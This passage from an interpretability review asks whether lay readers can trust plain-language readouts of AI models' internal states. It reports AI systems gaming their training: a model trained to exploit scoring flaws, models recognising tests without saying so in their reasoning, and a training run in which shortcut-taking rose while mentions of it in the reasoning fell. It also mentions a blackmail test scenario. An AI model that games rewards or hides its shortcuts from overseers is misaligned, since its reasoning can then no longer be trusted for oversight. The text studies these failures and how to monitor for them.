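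Some evidence suggests that knowing a network's architecture helps readers interpret its memory. A few AI students decoded the robot's numbers, while the philosophy students at the PatchLens workshop struggled with the idea that a transformer makes a prediction at every position. Knowing the architecture matters most when a reader has to decide what a number can mean or how to test whether the network uses it.

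The chess results are stronger evidence that knowledge of the task helps, although there was no control group. This knowledge matters most when someone has to recognise a pattern or think of a situation in which two labels would lead to different predictions.

The best-supported difference between good and bad readings is the habit of testing them, but this habit does not neatly separate experts from non-experts. Many of the data scientists accepted charts that should have made them suspicious, and a careful person from another field might have done better. Training in AI therefore probably gives people better access to a memory state and better tools for testing a label, but it does not ensure that they use those tools.

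No known study has shown AI experts and non-experts the same recurrent memory state and asked them the same questions. Ehsan and colleagues showed their two groups the same Q-values, but these were not a memory, and participants did not have to interpret them correctly. Researchers could fill this gap with the test that swaps the Doom agent's memory between episodes. They would need four groups: AI experts who play Doom, AI experts who don't, Doom players without AI training, and people with neither background. Half of each group would have to name an episode that could prove their label wrong before giving a final answer. If this step improved the experts' answers as much as everyone else's, AI training would not have solved the problem of people leaving their labels untested.

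## Whether a readable account of memory is a true one

Critics object that translating an agent's memory into plain English makes it easier to read without making the account true, and that people without AI training can't tell when the account is false. People test a label only if they doubt it, and plain English gives them little reason to. A panel beside the game with the words "remembers the blue sphere in the side room" doesn't seem to need interpreting, whereas a row of orange cells in DRLViz obviously does.

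At the Doom junction, where the agent turns left long after passing the sphere, such a panel could mislead a user in three ways.

| Failure | Example at the junction |
|---|---|
| Unused information | The memory does contain the sphere's position, but the agent turned left because it always turns left at junctions. |
| Omission | The panel shows only "three items collected" and leaves out the sphere's position, which decided the turn. |
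| Misreading | The panel correctly shows "sphere: left", and the user concludes that the agent can see the sphere now. |

Probes are prone to the first failure, and the merged states in the Pong diagrams were an example of omission. Newer methods write whole sentences about a network's state, and some of those sentences are false.

### Turning an activation into sentences

These methods work on the activations of transformers, not on recurrent memory. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models as a pair:

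1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives one activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short snippets of text, z.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the text and produces a list of numbers, AR(z).
3. Training adjusts both models to bring AR(z) closer to h.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

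FVE = 1 - (average of |h - AR(z)|²) / (average of |h - mean activation|²)

Suppose two activations are (0, 4) and (4, 0), so their mean is (2, 2) and each has a squared distance of 8 from it. If their reconstructions are (1, 3) and (3, 1), each has a squared error of 2, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 - 2/8 = 0.75. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

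This goal does not require the text to be in English. In some early runs, the verbalizer began to produce garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model and added a penalty for moving too far from that style.

An activation oracle answers questions instead of writing a summary. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a user inserts one or more activations into the oracle's prompt and asks about them in ordinary language. The oracle is also an adapted copy of the model under study. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden instruction or the words just before the activation, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

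Asking questions suits a lay user, but the oracle's answer may be a guess based on the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions raised or lowered scores by about 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident but unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

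### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false sentence

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. If the verbalizer writes "a king named Jungjong" for every passage about Korean dynastic records, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and recover the activation well, even when the passage does not mention him.

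Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out the checkable claims in the explanations and compare them with the original text. They found false claims "at a substantial rate", which further training did not reduce. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right topic did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one, which is some evidence that false details can help the reconstruction by acting as arbitrary codes. Both deletion effects were too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true.

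The researchers also paraphrased the explanations, reordered them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a secret code in the wording. This result does not rule out false details that identify an activation, because a French translation would still mention the king.

A lay reader can check a claim about the king against the original passage, but has no such passage for checking a claim about what the model believes or plans. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes, and on claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Someone who sees only one explanation can't look for recurring claims, and may not know to rely on themes.

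Publicity can add to the confusion. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *natural language autoencoders*, has a section about what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld point out that the company also warned that the explanations can be wrong, but that press reports later described the method as revealing models' actual thoughts. They fear that a regulator could treat an explanation as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence. This is plausible, though they report no study of what readers concluded.

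### A human check on descriptions of neurons

Most human studies of such descriptions concern single neurons, each of which produces one number. Researchers usually show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. This can make a poor description look good. If the top ten images are all terriers, "terrier" seems perfect, even if the neuron also responds to cats and ignores most other terriers.

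*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. Online workers saw a description of a neuron with 15 images at a time and selected the images that matched it. The researchers calculated the correlation between those choices and the neuron's activation, using images chosen to represent the neuron's whole range of activation. They tested five ways of writing descriptions on 100 neurons in each of two image-recognition networks. For each description, two workers judged each of 90 images.

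The best method had an average correlation of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. At that correlation, whether an image fits the description accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity. The other four methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Two of them used large language models to write detailed descriptions but did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that such descriptions are often too specific because they are based only on the images that activate the neuron most.

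Some of the poor fit comes from the workers, who were wrong about 13 per cent of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". For a rare concept, images marked by mistake outnumber those marked correctly. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, workers with that error rate would mark about 9 of them correctly and about 129 others by mistake. The researchers corrected for this by statistically combining the workers' answers, and in some analyses they also included a computer's estimate.

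The workers labelled images and did not have to judge whether a description fit a neuron. The study therefore shows that understandable descriptions can fit badly, but not whether lay people would notice. It also tested only what activates a neuron, not what the network does with that activation. No known study has asked lay readers to judge the sentences from an autoencoder or an oracle.

### Whether the model uses what the text describes

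To find out whether a model uses the information in an explanation, researchers can edit the explanation and convert it back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse and its rhymes, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ. They then changed the activation at that point:

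new h = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

Here α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and mostly ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same method worked consistently in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The Opus explanation may therefore have described a real plan at a layer where the model makes little use of it, or the reconstruction may have been too imprecise to change the rhyme.

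Adding "mouse" to an activation might make a model write about mice even if it had never planned a rhyme. The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation produced more odd numbers than a random change did, even though the edit did not include the word "odd". This is better evidence that the model used the information. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and it did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

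Šekrst and Geld accept that such a result connects the state to the choice, but argue that it doesn't show the state is a belief, since a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers would respond the same way. A lay reader who only wants to predict the next number can ignore this distinction, but it matters to someone deciding whether a model meant to deceive its user.

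### What the text leaves out

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the missing part may determine an action. Suppose the Doom agent had a text decoder, the agent's 128 memory elements varied equally and independently, and one of them recorded the sphere. A description that captured the other 127 perfectly would have an FVE of 127/128, or about 0.99, but would leave out the reason for the turn.

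Omissions also depend on which layer of the network is being explained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the network referred to this motive. Those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive, so a person who read only those would have had no sign that anything was missing.

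The decoder may also be unable to express some concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to put it into words. When an oracle answers "no", a user can't tell whether the concept was absent or the oracle couldn't express it.

Most users see the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, rather than a readout of activations, and this reasoning can also leave things out. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the autoencoder's explanations suggested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts that the model had recognised a test. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned this in writing. But in a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the written text showed this recognition more often than the explanations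 did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the explanations for tokens next to where the model wrote that it was being tested did not reflect it.

Training can make written reasoning less complete. Google described an example in October 2026, when it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and a longer document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

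| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80, but to someone who judged the model by its vocabulary, that fall would have looked like improvement.

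In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though it is only one pair of small runs. The evidence of the problem was in the solutions, and a lay reader could hardly have noticed it from the reasoning text, because reasoning that leaves out a shortcut looks like reasoning by a model that did not take one.

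### Reading a model's written reasoning

People can also misinterpret a model's reasoning when they have the full text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers could tell which sentences influenced later ones. They used the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on simple arithmetic problems. For each sentence, they removed an earlier one, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

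The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered 50 questions with four options, one of them correct, so guessing would average 25 per cent accuracy. They also saw how the new sentence began after the removal. Participants averaged 29.0 per cent, with individual scores ranging from 12 to 48 per cent. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40 per cent of the time. Spending longer on a question did not improve accuracy.

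One question shows why the task is so hard. In the problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the reader has to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters". The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began a different sentence. The sentence restating the problem, including the 60 metres, is a natural choice, but without it the model could still find the figure in the problem itself. The test therefore measures what led the model to write a particular sentence at that point, which is not always where the information came from, so a reader could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still do badly.

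The average also combines very different scores for the two models, 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9 per cent, which is below chance, on Qwen-3's. Participants seem to have chosen plausible sentences that happened to matter in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but not in Qwen-3's. With about 25 questions per model, however, the choice of questions may explain part of the gap.

Levy and colleagues conclude that a lack of expertise does not cause the difficulty, because neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning made a difference. The 68 people familiar with such reasoning scored 29 per cent, and the 12 who were not scored 30 per cent. But people can be familiar with AI reasoning without being trained to analyse it, and the study did not compare the participants with AI researchers. The study does show that an educated person can't reliably find the influential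 sentences just by reading. Removing a sentence and running the model again is a better method, and a tool could let lay people do this.

### Notes that chat assistants keep about their users

Some chat assistants also store short notes about a user, such as "is vegetarian", and use them in later conversations. Users can open the list and read the notes without a decoder, since they are written in plain language. This is probably the kind of AI memory that most people come across.

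But users rarely ask for the notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of them without a detectable command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a share of 95.36 per cent among 7,051 updates, and contrasted it with OpenAI's assurance that users are "in control of what ChatGPT remembers". These figures do not show how many people knew about the notes, because a user may see one appear or read the list later. The first study looked for explicit phrases, so it may have counted some indirect requests as automatic.

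*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) interviewed users about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some thought it was temporary storage for one conversation, and others thought it was an extension of the model's training data. Others described it as something that actively processes information, and some said they did not understand it.

Someone who holds either of the first two ideas could read every word of the list and still misjudge what the assistant will do. A person who believes that the memory lasts for only one conversation may mention an illness and expect the assistant to forget it. One who thinks of the memory as training data may see no point in deleting a note.

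None of these three studies tested whether users can tell how a note affects an answer. A note about a vegetarian diet may have no effect on a recipe if the user has already asked for one without meat. The list of notes also omits whatever the model infers from the current conversation, such as the estimates of age and income that TalkTuner displayed. A user can check whether a note affects answers by asking the same question in several new conversations before and after deleting it.

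### Whether changing the state makes up for a poor readout

Supporters of translation can reply that a readout doesn't have to be completely true if users can change the state and watch what happens. TalkTuner's users found biased answers this way, even though the panel was often wrong about the users themselves. A control also lets people act on their doubts, which a sentence alone does not.

How well this works depends on the failure. If the information is unused, changing it should have no effect, and the user will learn that the readout matters less than it seemed. If the user has misread the readout, the result of a change may surprise them, but only if they made a prediction first. Users cannot change an item that the readout leaves out. At the Doom junction, a user with a button for "three items collected" could press it repeatedly without discovering the sphere.

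One attempt proves little, even when the model does use the information. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" failed about half the time, so a user who tried it once would have about an even chance of wrongly rejecting the explanation. If attempts are independent, four in a row would all fail about 6 per cent of the time. A useless control can also appear to work, because the model's answers ordinarily vary.

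A successful change can also make a false readout look correct. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference between the two versions carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction. Researchers could test for this in the mouse experiment by making the same edit where the model had no plan to mention a rabbit. If the mouse appeared just as often, its appearance in the original experiment would be weak evidence that the explanation was right.

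They prefer tests in which the change does not directly insert the expected answer. In an earlier experiment they describe, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The researchers had not inserted Sacramento, so the model must have used the state to work out the capital. A lay person can understand this result and could probably learn to design similar tests, such as changing the remembered location of the sphere and predicting that the agent will turn right.

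Nobody seems to have tested whether controls help lay users recognise a false readout. Researchers could show people 20 readouts of a language model's state, half of them swapped with readouts from other conversations on similar topics. One group would only read them, while the other could also edit them and see the model's new answers. Both groups would then judge which readouts were genuine. In a second round, the researchers would take some genuine readouts, delete an item known to have decided the answer, and ask whether anything important was missing. Controls might well help in the first round and make no difference in the second. They could also lower accuracy in the first round if people took every successful edit as proof that the original readout was true.
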